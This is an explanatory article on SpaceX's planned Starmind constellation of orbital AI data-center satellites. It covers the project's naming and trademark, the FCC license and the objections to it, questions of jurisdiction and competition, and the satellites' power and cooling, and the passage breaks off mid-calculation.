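# Starmind: SpaceX's plan for AI data centers in orbit

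## What Starmind is and how the name was received

Starmind is SpaceX's name for a planned constellation of up to one million satellites that would run artificial intelligence (AI) models in orbit. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company led by Elon Musk, wants each satellite to carry computer processors, draw electricity from its own solar panels and send the results to Earth. The first satellite design is called AI1, and SpaceX plans to fly the first prototypes in early 2027.

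The US government also uses the name for the whole constellation. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, authorized SpaceX to build a "Starmind" constellation of up to a million orbital data centers, the space journalist Leonard David reports in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (2026). An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry processors for general computing and send the results to Earth. Counting every satellite as a data center is generous, because a data center on the ground holds long rows of server racks, which are cabinets of processors, and Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* puts one AI1 satellite roughly on a par with a single rack.

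Everyday usage is looser. On August 4, 2026, SpaceX announced that it was working with the chip company Nvidia on the computing hardware for what Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026) calls the "Starmind AI1 satellite". Basenor sells Tesla accessories and runs a blog that follows announcements by Musk and his companies. According to its *Starmind V1 in Data Centers* (2026), Musk applied the name "Starmind V1" to the satellite design the same day and said that a version without the space-specific parts would go into data centers on the ground, which extends the name to machines that stay on Earth. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026) calls a single craft a "Starmind AI satellite", while Hively's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (2026) uses the name for the whole undertaking. SpaceX's own web page,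 *STARMIND*, has the clearest usage. It calls the design AI1 and the craft "AI satellites", and uses Starmind as the heading for everything. A headline in 2027 about the launch of "Starmind" may therefore refer to one prototype.

### Why SpaceX wants data centers in orbit

An AI data center is a building full of processors, mainly GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. They are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by running thousands of GPUs in step for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Notebookcheck describes Starmind as a system for inference. Inference suits scattered machines better than training does because a single rack can often answer a request on its own.

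Both kinds of work use a lot of electricity, and the chips turn nearly all of it into heat. A typical AI data center can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, according to Space Daily's *A typical AI-focused data centre can consume as much electricity as 100,000* (2026). At about a kilowatt per home, that is about 100 megawatts. SpaceX lists an average of 120 kilowatts of computing power for each AI1 satellite, so matching one such data center would take more than 800 satellites.

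A data center on the ground needs a power supply, and new power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Michigan Public (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centers will roughly double their electricity consumption, to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, by the end of the decade. Some companies are building their own gas turbines, and others are investing in nuclear power. Philip Johnston, who runs the startup Starcloud, told the broadcaster that the world is quickly running short of places for new energy projects. Johnston has an interest in saying so, because he also hopes to build data centers in orbit. But the shortage of power is real enough that companies with no plans for space are spending heavily to get around it.

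A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would use 120 gigawatts, or about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the agency expects every data center on Earth to use by 2030. The million is an upper limit, though, and SpaceX could launch far fewer. Even ten thousand satellites would use 1.2 gigawatts, as much as a dozen of the typical centers that Space Daily describes.

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. SpaceX intends to fly AI1 about 600 kilometers up, where a satellite circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half and, in most orbits, spends about a third of that time in the Earth's shadow. A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of that shadow. The Earth is slightly wider at the equator, and the pull of this bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At the right tilt, the plane turns about one degree a day, matching the Earth's movement around the Sun, so the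 orbit keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. A satellite that follows the line between day and night in such an orbit has the Sun in view nearly all the time, with no clouds or air in the way. SpaceX calls the supply "continuous", but Musk's phrase in February, "near-constant", was more accurate because even this orbit passes through shadow for part of the year.

Starmind is easy to confuse with Starlink, the very large constellation SpaceX already runs to provide internet access. InternetUA's *Мільйон супутників для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report, explains the difference: a Starlink satellite passes data along without analyzing it, like a cable in space, whereas a Starmind satellite would run the AI model itself. Starmind's AI1 satellites would send their results by laser to Starlink satellites, which would carry them to the ground, so SpaceX does not have to build a second delivery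 network from scratch. SpaceX also describes AI1 as simpler than the Starlink satellites it already makes in large numbers.

### How a rocket company came to own an AI developer

SpaceX applied to the FCC for the constellation on January 30, 2026, before the project had a public name. SpaceX wrote in the filing that it wanted to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, 2026). On February 2, it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, entirely with stock, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Files 'SpaceXAI' Trademark for Orbital Computing* (2026). xAI operates the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. The purchase gave SpaceX a large user of computing power, so Starmind would have at least one customer even if no outside company rented its chips. The AI business became SpaceXAI on July 6, according to Gizmodo (2026), and in October Euronews' *Superintelligenz* (2026)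 reported a further change to SpaceXSI.

SpaceX also went public that year. On June 8, US time, Musk published a half-hour video that included a drawing and specifications of AI1. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) described the satellite project as "driving" the coming offering. SpaceX offered about 555.6 million shares at $135 each, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to Struhsaker (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*. Trading began on the Nasdaq on Friday, June 12. The shares closed near $161, up 19%, which put the company's value above $2 trillion, and the investment blog Awesome Capital, in *SpaceX IPO Lifts Off As Data Center Race Moves From Ashburn* (2026), credited part of the excitement to orbital data centers, along with the Starship rocket. The plan for orbital data centers probably helped sell the shares, but the name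 Starmind could not have, because it became public only after the listing.

### From trademark to web page

The name surfaced in a trademark application for STARMIND, which X.AI LLC of Palo Alto, California, filed on June 22, 2026, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO, 2026). Notebookcheck's *SpaceX names its AI Orbital Data Center satellite constellation*, like other early coverage, credits the filing to SpaceX. SpaceX owned xAI by then, so the error changes little about who controls the name, but it obscures xAI's role in the name's origin.

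The US application claims priority from six earlier filings in Jamaica, five from December 22, 2025 and one from May 26, 2026. An applicant who files in a second country within six months can keep the date of the first filing, so the deadline for using the December filings was June 22. Somebody had therefore filed for the name "Starmind" on xAI's behalf more than a month before SpaceX filed with the FCC and before it bought xAI. It is harder to tell whether the name already referred to a satellite constellation, because the record does not show which goods each Jamaican filing covered, and the US list runs from satellites and hardware for "orbital computing" to computer games, video on demand and trade shows.

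xAI also had no registered trademark that summer. As of August 25, the trademark office had not yet assigned an examiner to the application. In June, InternetUA reported that SpaceX had "officially approved" the trademark and cited the FCC, but its link led to the trademark office.

Musk confirmed in a one-word reply on X on Tuesday, June 23, the day after the filing, that Starmind was the constellation's name. Mike Wall (2026), in *Another 'Star' is born*, grouped it with the existing names Starship, Starlink, Starshield, Starfall and Starbase. Sina's *马斯克官宣 starmind 太空 ai 算力,规划 100 万颗计算卫星入轨* (2026) gives the date as June 24, probably because China is twelve hours ahead of New York and further ahead of Texas.

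Accounts that date the Starmind brand to July are usually describing its web page. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026) dates the page to July 9, citing posts on X by Sawyer Merritt, who covers Musk's companies there. Two days later, Notebookcheck wrote that SpaceX had "now officialized" Starmind, which readers who had missed the June reply on social media could easily mistake for the naming itself. The change from xAI to SpaceXAI in the same week added to the confusion. The page gave the name a more official standing, because until then the public evidence for it consisted of a legal filing and the June reply. SpaceX now lists Starmind as a product line on its home page, next to Starship, Falcon 9 and Starshield.

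### An older company with the same name

Another AI business had long been using the name. Starmind International AG started in Zurich in 2010 and sells software that helps large organizations find out which employees know what. An employee types in a question and the system sends it to a suitable colleague, according to startup.ch's *Starmind International AG*. Its clients include Pepsico, Roche and Accenture. The American company Capacity, which automates customer support, bought it in early 2026. Longobardi reported the purchase in *Starmind acquired by US AI platform Capacity* (2026) on March 31, less than three months before xAI's US application.

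xAI's lawyers seem to have known about the Swiss firm. In each of its five classes of goods and services, the application excludes anything that would "identify internal experts in an enterprise" and use only that information to route communications among staff. This is the Swiss company's business and hardly anyone else's, so coincidence is unlikely. The record does not show whether xAI wrote the exclusion on its own initiative or after talking to the other side.

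No dispute between the two has become public, but this is limited evidence that they agree. Outsiders can formally oppose a US trademark only after an examiner has approved it for publication, and in August the application had not reached an examiner. xAI has been in a trademark dispute before, though not over Starmind. Bloomberg's *Blockchain Gaming Company Says Musk’s X.AI Infringes Trademark* (2025) reports that the gaming company Ex Populus sued xAI in August 2025 over the name "XAI", accusing it of trying to "bully" a smaller firm out of a registered trademark.

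### How the press received the name and the plan

The name caused little argument. Reporters treated it as another SpaceX name beginning with "Star" and moved on to the satellites. Some outlets repeated SpaceX's case for them, while others checked it.

Much of the reporting in the days after June 23 belongs to the first group. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals 'Starmind', SpaceX's planned AI satellite megaconstellation* (2026) told readers in Pakistan that orbit "saves the expense of cooling". SpaceX itself claims only that its satellites will cut the power spent on cooling by an order of magnitude, and the design still needs large radiators, panels that get rid of heat by emitting infrared light. The newspaper also repeated Musk's remark that a million such satellites would be a first step toward a civilization that can use all the energy of its star. Their combined 120 gigawatts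 would be less than a thousand-trillionth of the Sun's output.

InternetUA clearly distinguished Starlink from Starmind, but it also promised users answers from orbit within milliseconds. A signal can reach a satellite overhead in that time, but an AI model usually needs far longer to generate an answer, wherever it runs. Notebookcheck opened its June report by saying that SpaceX was preparing to launch up to a million satellites in 2027, but later in the article it said that only prototypes would fly early that year and that volume production would begin toward the end of it. The site added that success at any scale "remains to be seen", and in July it mentioned experts' doubts about cooling and crowded orbits in one sentence, without examining them.

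Some of this enthusiasm was unnecessary, since SpaceX's own page has a section headed "Limiting Factors", which includes the mass that rockets must lift and the supply of chips. The page may explain the obstacles better than some of the news coverage does.

An article on the trading site Webull, *Could SpaceX's Starmind Make Amazon's, Microsoft's, and Google's Cloud Businesses Obsolete?*, treated the constellation as a possible threat to the largest cloud providers, though no AI1 was yet in orbit and the product had neither a price nor a delivery date. More usefully, Eric Berger of the technology site Ars Technica worked through the costs in July and concluded, according to Basenor, that the business depends on exceptional performance from Starship.

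Cooling received the most careful attention, some of it before the name was known. On June 12, the day of the stock listing, Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) explained why computers are hard to cool in space, even though space is cold. On Earth, air carries heat away from a machine, but in a vacuum the heat has to leave as radiation. Ariel Ekblaw, a co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, compared the satellites to "little volcanoes of servers". The article also raised the cost of launch and the difficulty of repairing or upgrading computers in orbit.

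Some checks of the claims favored SpaceX. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an analysis from May, found the cooling problem easier than most people assume. It calculated that lightweight carbon-fiber radiators could shed at least 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those of the International Space Station's generation, but noted that nobody has deployed radiators of that quality at the necessary scale. It found more uncertainty in whether Starship launches would become cheap and frequent enough, and whether chip factories could then keep up. Ekblaw's and Forethought's views are compatible, since removing the heat takes serious engineering but may still be a small part of the total cost.

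Anne Wainscott-Sargent's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026), in the trade magazine Via Satellite, had experts debate whether orbital data centers were a real opportunity or another round of hype. Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026) covered astronomers' objections, which computing and business reporters mostly passed over. Each AI1 would be about 70 meters across, wider than a Boeing 747, and astronomers fear that bright moving objects of that size will spoil the images of the Rubin Observatory, a telescope that surveys very faint parts of the sky. Better chips would not solve that problem, and cheaper rockets could make it worse.

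The harshest criticism of orbital data centers predated the name Starmind. An IBM explainer collected several examples in the spring. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called the idea "ridiculous" in present conditions, and the research firm Gartner had described the excitement as "peak insanity" and expected practical uses to be decades away, if they came at all. Altman competes with Musk, which is a reason to give his comment less weight, but Gartner's forecast is harder to dismiss on those grounds. Musk, by contrast, predicted in March that AI computing would become cheaper in space than on the ground within perhaps two or three years. Both forecasts concern the future cost of hardware that had yet to fly, and the naming in June added no evidence for either.

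The partnership with Nvidia in August made the plan more concrete, and some coverage began to examine it more closely. Open Magazine named heat, radiation, bandwidth, repairs and launch costs as reasons why space might prove a "brutal" place for an AI factory, and Hively described in Engadget what Nvidia's chips would face in orbit. Space Daily had by then concluded that near-constant sunlight makes computing in orbit physically plausible, but that whether it can grow to a useful size depends on radiators, launch mass, networking, radiation and debris.

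## Getting permission for a million satellites

SpaceX needed a license from the FCC because Starmind's satellites will carry radios as a backup for controlling a satellite whose laser link has failed. Lasers, which the FCC does not license, will carry nearly all the traffic. Because the FCC had authority over the radios, it became the main US agency to rule on the constellation as a whole, and much of the dispute was about how far its review should extend beyond radio. National Law Review's *Bringing Order to Orbit* (2026) had noted in March that applications for orbital data centers raise questions about the scope of the FCC's powers in space.

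The case took just under ten months. SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026, and the FCC opened the application to public comment on February 4. Opponents had until March 6 to file, and SpaceX answered them on March 16. On November 25, the FCC granted part of the request and deferred the rest in order DA 26-1273.

### What SpaceX asked for

The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the notice that opened the comment period, outlines the request. SpaceX wanted to fly up to a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, in layers, or shells, no more than 50 kilometers thick. Some would follow sun-synchronous orbits, which pass close to the poles. The others would follow orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator, which would never take them farther north than about Cairo or New Orleans.

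An example layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the March reply to opponents, contains 998,240 satellites in four groups:

| Altitude | Type of orbit | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | about 30 degrees | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | sun-synchronous | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | about 30 degrees | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | sun-synchronous | 253,858 |

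Half of these satellites would fly at an inclination of 30 degrees and cross the Earth's shadow on every orbit, so only the other half would get near-constant sunlight. Each sun-synchronous group would have 22 rings, each with more than 11,000 satellites spaced roughly four kilometers apart. None of the four groups is near an altitude of 600 kilometers, where AI1 is to fly, so the layout is for a later stage of the project.

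For the backup radio, SpaceX asked for 18.3–19.3 gigahertz from satellite to ground and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz from ground to satellite. Both ranges belong to the Ka-band, which many internet satellites also use. SpaceX offered to operate there on a "non-interference, unprotected basis", so Starmind would have to avoid interfering with other users and accept any interference from them.

SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several rules. When operators apply for the same frequencies, the FCC normally considers their applications together in a processing round, so that the first applicant cannot shut out the rest. SpaceX asked to skip this round. It also asked for exemptions from the deployment deadlines, which ordinarily give an operator six years to launch half of a constellation and nine years to launch all of it, and from the surety bond, which an operator forfeits if it does not build what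 it has a license for. Finally, SpaceX asked to leave some details of its radio beams and orbital planes off the FCC's standard form.

SpaceX argued that processing rounds exist to keep one operator from blocking others, and that a system with no priority over its frequencies cannot block anyone. The FCC had itself proposed in October 2025 to drop the bond for systems it licenses outside a round. SpaceX said less to justify the exemption from deadlines, arguing mainly that "rigid milestones would stifle iteration" while demand for AI was surging. The argument about blocking works well for frequencies but less well for orbits, because a million satellites can get in other operators' way even when they aren't transmitting.

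### The objections and the FCC's rulings

Amazon, which is building its own internet constellation, petitioned the FCC to deny the application. So did Viasat, another satellite internet company, and the American Astronomical Society. The rocket company Blue Origin, NASA and several environmental and scientific groups sent comments. In its reply, SpaceX is courteous to NASA and the astronomers but accuses its commercial rivals of "fearmongering", so their arguments may well be stronger in their own petitions than in SpaceX's summary.

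Viasat warned of harmful radio interference in the Ka-band. SpaceX said Viasat had wrongly assumed that every satellite would transmit all the time, and that the radios would turn on only to repair a failed laser link. WISPA, an association of wireless internet providers, and the equipment maker Cambium Networks worried about interference with microwave links on the ground that use part of the same band. SpaceX replied that its signals would stay within the power limits that protect such links. It added that the only ground systems still allowed in that part of the band date from June 2000 or earlier and must make way for satellites if asked.

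The FCC answered Viasat's objection more completely than any other by turning SpaceX's assurances into license conditions. It granted SpaceX the whole uplink band and 18.8–19.3 gigahertz for the downlink, half of what SpaceX had requested, and limited both to backup and emergency use, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX must coordinate with present and future satellite operators in those bands and stop transmitting immediately if someone documents harmful interference. The constant transmission that Viasat feared would therefore breach the license.

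Amazon called the application speculative and anticompetitive, and accused SpaceX of "warehousing", which means holding rights to keep others out. SpaceX considered these complaints contradictory, since a constellation that never launches could hardly hurt competitors. But the complaints are consistent, because a claim to many orbital shells can discourage rivals and their investors even if SpaceX never launches the satellites.

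SpaceX also attacked Amazon's record. Amazon had a license for 3,236 satellites, had launched 180 by SpaceX's count, and had asked for more time on January 30, the day SpaceX filed for Starmind. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr had already made a similar point on X on March 11, while the application was pending. He wrote that Amazon should worry about its coming shortfall of roughly 1,000 satellites instead of petitioning against companies that were launching. SpaceX quoted the post in its reply. Carr's remark gives opponents some reason to doubt the agency's neutrality. Amazon's lateness also doesn't show that SpaceX can launch a million satellites. SpaceX's more than 10,000 working Starlink satellites are much better evidence, though Starmind would be about a hundred times larger.

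The FCC refused to exempt SpaceX from deadlines and wrote a special schedule for it, but required no bond, according to *Starmind: licensed, not proven* (Canales, 2026). This was a small concession, because under the ordinary rules the bond would have risen to about $5 million, too little to influence a company that investors valued at more than $1 trillion. Glenn Canales, who once worked at Viasat, expects a pilot fleet at most.

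Amazon said Starmind would form a "wall of satellites" that other companies' rockets would struggle to pass. SpaceX answered that the satellites would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It correctly calculated this figure by adding up the volumes of imaginary tubes, each one kilometer wide, along the roughly 1,500 orbital paths in its example, then dividing by the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers available. But the share of volume is a poor measure of congestion, because the satellites move at more than seven kilometers a second and their paths cross those of other spacecraft. It doesn't account for the number of close approaches, which matters more.

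SpaceX's operating record is a better defense. SpaceX said it had launched over 10,000 Starlink satellites without serious trouble finding launch times, and had moved satellites out of the way of Amazon's launches. NASA asked for more detail about orbits and schedules to plan its own launches, and SpaceX promised to share it. Blue Origin wanted the license to state that SpaceX gains no rights to particular orbital shells. SpaceX said it had never claimed any, but objected to including the statement only in its own license. The FCC approved the constellation despite the complaints about crowding, but limited its altitude to 1,002 kilometers instead of 2,000.

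**Astronomy.** The American Astronomical Society feared that the satellites would spoil observations in visible light and at radio wavelengths. SpaceX said that it was designing the satellites to be fainter than magnitude 7, which is barely visible even under the darkest skies, and would work with observatories on the heat from the radiators. It also said that the FCC had no jurisdiction over brightness. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC agreed, ruling that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. By that reasoning, the FCC has little basis to enforce SpaceX's magnitude target.

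The society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". It argued that the FCC ought to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. SpaceX's reply does not really answer this argument. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses rocket launches, reviews the environmental effects of launches, but a satellite's brightness years later is not one of them.

**Environmental review.** The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. The nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility was among the groups that wanted the FCC to do this for Starmind. It made its case in *Comment* (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026). Dinah Bear brought some legal expertise to the submission as a former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that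 oversees the act.

SpaceX argued that the act does not apply in space, because it excludes decisions with effects "located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". It also argued that even if the act did apply, the FCC's rules exempt satellite licenses from individual review unless opponents show "extraordinary circumstances", and that the FCC and the courts had already rejected the same complaints about Starlink. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FCC's refusal to order an environmental assessment of Starlink's second generation. In a separate case in 2022, it found Viasat's fear of a collision too speculative to give the company standing to sue on that ground.

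The first argument is the weaker one. Sunlight reflected by satellites reaches telescopes in Arizona, and satellites that burn up leave metal particles in air that circulates over the United States, so the effects are not "entirely" elsewhere. The precedents are a stronger defense, but the 2024 case concerned a license for 7,500 satellites, and Starmind could have 130 times as many. A judge could reasonably ask whether a conclusion about the smaller number still holds for the larger one. SpaceX conceded "current gaps in scientific understanding" of how satellites burn up and said it would start with far fewer than the maximum to monitor the effects.

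Canales reports that the FCC issued the license without an environmental review. The agency's ruling on jurisdiction means only that it will not consider the environmental effects, and does not establish how large they are.

### What the license allows

EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes the order's wording, "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions". The satellites may fly at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. The upper limit was cut from 2,000 kilometers, but it matches the highest altitude in SpaceX's example layout, so the cut excluded none of the orbits in that layout.

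Smith reports that the order permits six combinations of altitude and inclination. Four of the six altitude bands are above 600 kilometers, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). These four are probably the groups in SpaceX's example, and the two lower bands were probably added for the first satellites. If so, the approved inclinations are also the two that SpaceX requested. Boucher (2026) points out in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that the first satellites would fly just below a group of Canadian ones.

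The part the FCC deferred is SpaceX's request to dispose of some old satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere. GeekRadar reports that SpaceX must still give the agency a debris plan for the bands above 600 kilometers. This may be the most important limit in the license, because all 998,240 satellites in SpaceX's example are above 600 kilometers. If SpaceX keeps to that example, nearly the whole constellation depends on a decision the FCC has not made.

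The license also sets four deadlines:

| Date | Satellites in operation | Years after the grant |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 7 |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 9 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 12 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 14 |

SpaceX should easily meet the first one, since it plans to fly prototypes in early 2027. The second is much harder, because it requires about nine times as many satellites as the roughly 11,000 SpaceX now has in orbit. Half of the constellation would not be due until the final two years.

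The intervals match those of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use between countries. Under the ITU's rules, an operator has seven years to start using its frequencies. After that, it has two years to reach 10% of its constellation, five years to reach 50% and seven years to reach 100%. The FCC seems to have replaced its own six-and-nine-year schedule with this more lenient international one.

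#### What a missed deadline would cost

Press accounts of the order list the deadlines but no penalty for missing them, so the ordinary rules are the best guide. When a constellation falls short, the FCC normally cuts the license back to the satellites already in use. The ITU is more lenient at first. An operator that misses the 10% mark can keep its claim to ten times the number of satellites it has launched, and one that misses the 50% mark can keep twice the number. If SpaceX had 5,000 Starmind satellites in orbit in November 2035, the FCC would normally cut its license to 5,000, while the ITU would still recognize a plan for 50,000.

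SpaceX would not pay a fine in either case for the satellites it had not launched. It would lose permission it was not using, and could apply again. It could also ask for more time, as Amazon did in January. The main problem with missing a deadline would be uncertainty, because SpaceX would have to seek new permission from an FCC under different leadership, and might face stronger competitors.

This is also why the license does not oblige SpaceX to launch a million satellites. It permits "up to" that number, and the deadlines determine how long the permission for unlaunched satellites lasts. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* notes that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch them all. An applicant with no bond at stake has good reason to request the largest number it can imagine using, so the request for a million is weak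 evidence of how many satellites SpaceX expects to build.

#### Reports and the length of the license

SpaceX must report to the FCC twice a year, by January 1 and July 1. According to Newsweek, each report must give the number of satellites deployed, the number that communicated with Earth during the period and the number taken out of operation. These figures will separate working satellites from dead ones, but they will not show how much computing the satellites do, because a satellite whose processors have failed can still communicate with Earth.

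The license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working, CircleID reports. Starting early therefore has the small drawback of making the license expire sooner. If a prototype counts as the first satellite in 2027, the license will expire in 2042, only about two years after the deadline for the full constellation.

#### Whether opponents can still challenge it

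FCC staff issued the order under delegated authority (the "DA" in its number), without a vote of the commissioners. Opponents have 30 days, until late December 2026, to ask the staff to reconsider the decision or the commissioners to review it. They must go to the commissioners before they can go to court. A request for review does not automatically suspend the license, so SpaceX can go ahead in the meantime.

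Amazon and Viasat would have to persuade FCC commissioners whose chairman called the approval "historic" the day it came out. A court might be more receptive, especially on environmental review, where the FCC's position means no agency assesses the effects of satellites in orbit. But the D.C. Circuit's earlier rulings favor the FCC, and Viasat has already lost there once.

### Permission to launch, and radio users abroad

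The license covers the satellites but not their launches, which need the FAA's approval. Each launch site also has its own limits and environmental reviews. Agencies have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, according to Canales, while SpaceX says its goal will take thousands. SpaceX will have to apply for the rest, and each application will have its own objectors. It will also be hard for SpaceX to argue that the FAA shouldn't consider the environmental effects of launches, because it told the FCC that those effects are the FAA's responsibility.

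Other countries have a say over the radio frequencies. The United States has to register the constellation's frequencies with the ITU, and SpaceX has to coordinate with foreign operators that registered the same frequencies earlier. Starmind's modest use of radio should make coordination easier than it was for Starlink, which sends internet traffic to millions of customers by radio. Foreign governments also control any ground stations on their territory. Starmind's results will reach the ground through Starlink, so they can go directly only to countries that allow Starlink to operate.

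No international body assigns orbits close to the Earth the way the ITU handles frequencies. Gregory Radisic, a lawyer who teaches space law at Bond University, told Newsweek that every other country and company "will have to maneuver around" the system. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, Radisic said, the United States is responsible for what SpaceX does in space and must show "due regard" for other countries' interests. He wants the ITU and the UN's committee on outer space to take part in decisions of this size. But the treaty gives neither a veto, and "due regard" has no agreed numerical definition. A country that objected to Starmind's crowding or brightness could complain to Washington and ask for consultations, but could not revoke the license.

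### Which country's law governs a computer in orbit

Forethought's analysis raised two concerns about who would control orbital data centers. One is that jurisdiction over them is unclear.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a country that has a space object on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over that object while it is in space, much as a ship on the high seas is under the law of the country whose flag it flies. Other countries gain no authority over a satellite when it passes above them. SpaceX is an American company with an American license, and it launches mainly from American soil, so the United States will almost certainly register the satellites. Renting processors to a foreign customer would not change that.

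The law on which government is in charge is therefore clearer than Forethought's concern suggests. The US government can also enforce its rules in practice. Although it cannot send an inspector to a satellite, SpaceX's managers, engineers and control centers are within reach of American courts, which could order the company to shut down a model or hand over data.

It is much less clear which American laws apply. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country's borders unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Congress did so for patents, with a provision that treats an invention used aboard an American spacecraft as used in the United States. Most statutes have no such provision. A future AI law that covers a model in a Texas data center might not clearly cover the same model 600 kilometers above it, unless the law explicitly includes orbit or places its duties on the company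 instead of the machine.

In arguing against environmental review, SpaceX called satellite operations "inarguably extraterritorial" and cited the Outer Space Treaty's ban on claiming sovereignty over outer space. "Inarguably" is too strong, because that ban concerns territory, and under Article VIII the satellites themselves remain subject to American jurisdiction. If courts accepted SpaceX's reasoning broadly, operators could try it against other laws.

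The European Union's data protection rules also cover companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever they process the data. Someone in Berlin who sends a question to Starmind would in principle have the same rights as if a data center in Virginia handled it. Countries that require certain data to stay within their borders would probably not let companies keep it in orbit instead.

The bigger change is that an orbital data center has no host country. If SpaceX built a data center in Germany, German officials could inspect the building or cut off its electricity. If a Starmind satellite served German users from orbit, Germany would have to act against the company's local business or the satellite's connections to the ground.

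The license does little to fill these gaps. Its reported conditions cover radio, deployment, reporting and disposal, but not the AI models that the satellites will run. American agencies divide oversight of spacecraft by function. The FCC handles radio, the FAA handles launches and re-entries, and the Commerce Department licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. Running an AI model does not clearly fall under any of these. Forethought's first concern is therefore justified in a narrower form. The responsible country is known, but most of the rules it would enforce do not exist yet.

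### Rivals that may need SpaceX's rockets

Forethought is also concerned that a single company would own both the rockets and an AI developer. SpaceX became such a company when it bought xAI, three days after filing its application.

The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, lists nine companies that plan to put data centers in orbit, including five American companies that need the FCC's approval, Smith reports. So far only SpaceX has it. The FCC told applicants that it would decide the other cases under its regular procedures, according to EconoTimes. China, which is outside the FCC's reach, intends to launch AI data centers over the next five years and to have an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, its state media reported this year.

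Formally, SpaceX's head start gives it no power over other operators. It has no priority in using its radio frequencies, and it told the FCC that it had never sought to exclude anyone from an orbit and that its narrow shells would leave room for "multiple competing similarly-sized systems". The Outer Space Treaty also leaves space free for all countries to use and forbids any of them to claim part of it.

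None of this gives competitors a way to launch their satellites. SpaceX calls itself the world's leading launch provider, and a startup without its own rockets may have to buy launches from SpaceX while trying to compete with it. SpaceX has carried other operators' satellites for years, including more than 1,000 on shared flights by its own count, which is evidence that it will serve rivals. But those customers were buying capacity that SpaceX could spare. A constellation of a million satellites could take up every Starship flight for years, and SpaceX would then have to choose between selling a launch to a competitor and using it for its own AI business.

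The treaty regulates countries and has no rules on competition between companies. The reported terms of the license do not require SpaceX to sell launches to rivals or to charge them what it charges itself. Antitrust law could still apply, but such cases usually take years and begin after the harm has occurred. Blue Origin and China have their own rockets, so SpaceX would not have orbit to itself. For an American startup, though, Forethought's second concern is stronger than its first, because even if the FCC lets the startup operate, SpaceX may still decide when the startup's satellites launch.

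## Powering and cooling each satellite

At full load, an AI1 satellite must generate about 150 kilowatts of electricity from sunlight and shed nearly all of that energy as heat. Both jobs need large, light structures that unfold in orbit. SpaceX has released enough numbers to check whether its design is plausible, but has not defined several of them.

### AI1's published figures

SpaceX lists four specifications on its Starmind page:

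| Specification | Value | What SpaceX leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed height | 20 m | Which parts it includes |
| Wingspan | 70 m | How much of it is solar array |
| Computing power | 150 kW peak, 120 kW average | How long a peak can last |
| "Vehicle efficiency" | 70 kW per ton | Which power, which ton and which parts |

The page gives no area for the solar array or the radiator, so those figures come from press reports on the video Musk posted in June. Quartz (2026) reported solar panels rated at 150 kilowatts in total, with an output of 250 watts per square meter. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* reported up to 110 square meters of unfolding radiators with liquid running through them.

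SpaceX has not published a mass either, but 150 kilowatts of peak power at 70 kilowatts per ton implies about 2.1 metric tons. The mass would be 1.7 metric tons if the 70 refers to average power, or 1.9 if it refers to peak power per US ton. It is also unclear whether the mass includes propellant or the computer itself. The calculations below use 2.1 metric tons.

### How large the solar array has to be

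Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,361 watts per square meter. An array's area follows from that figure and from the efficiency of its cells, which is the share of sunlight they turn into electricity:

area = power ÷ (1,361 W/m² × efficiency)

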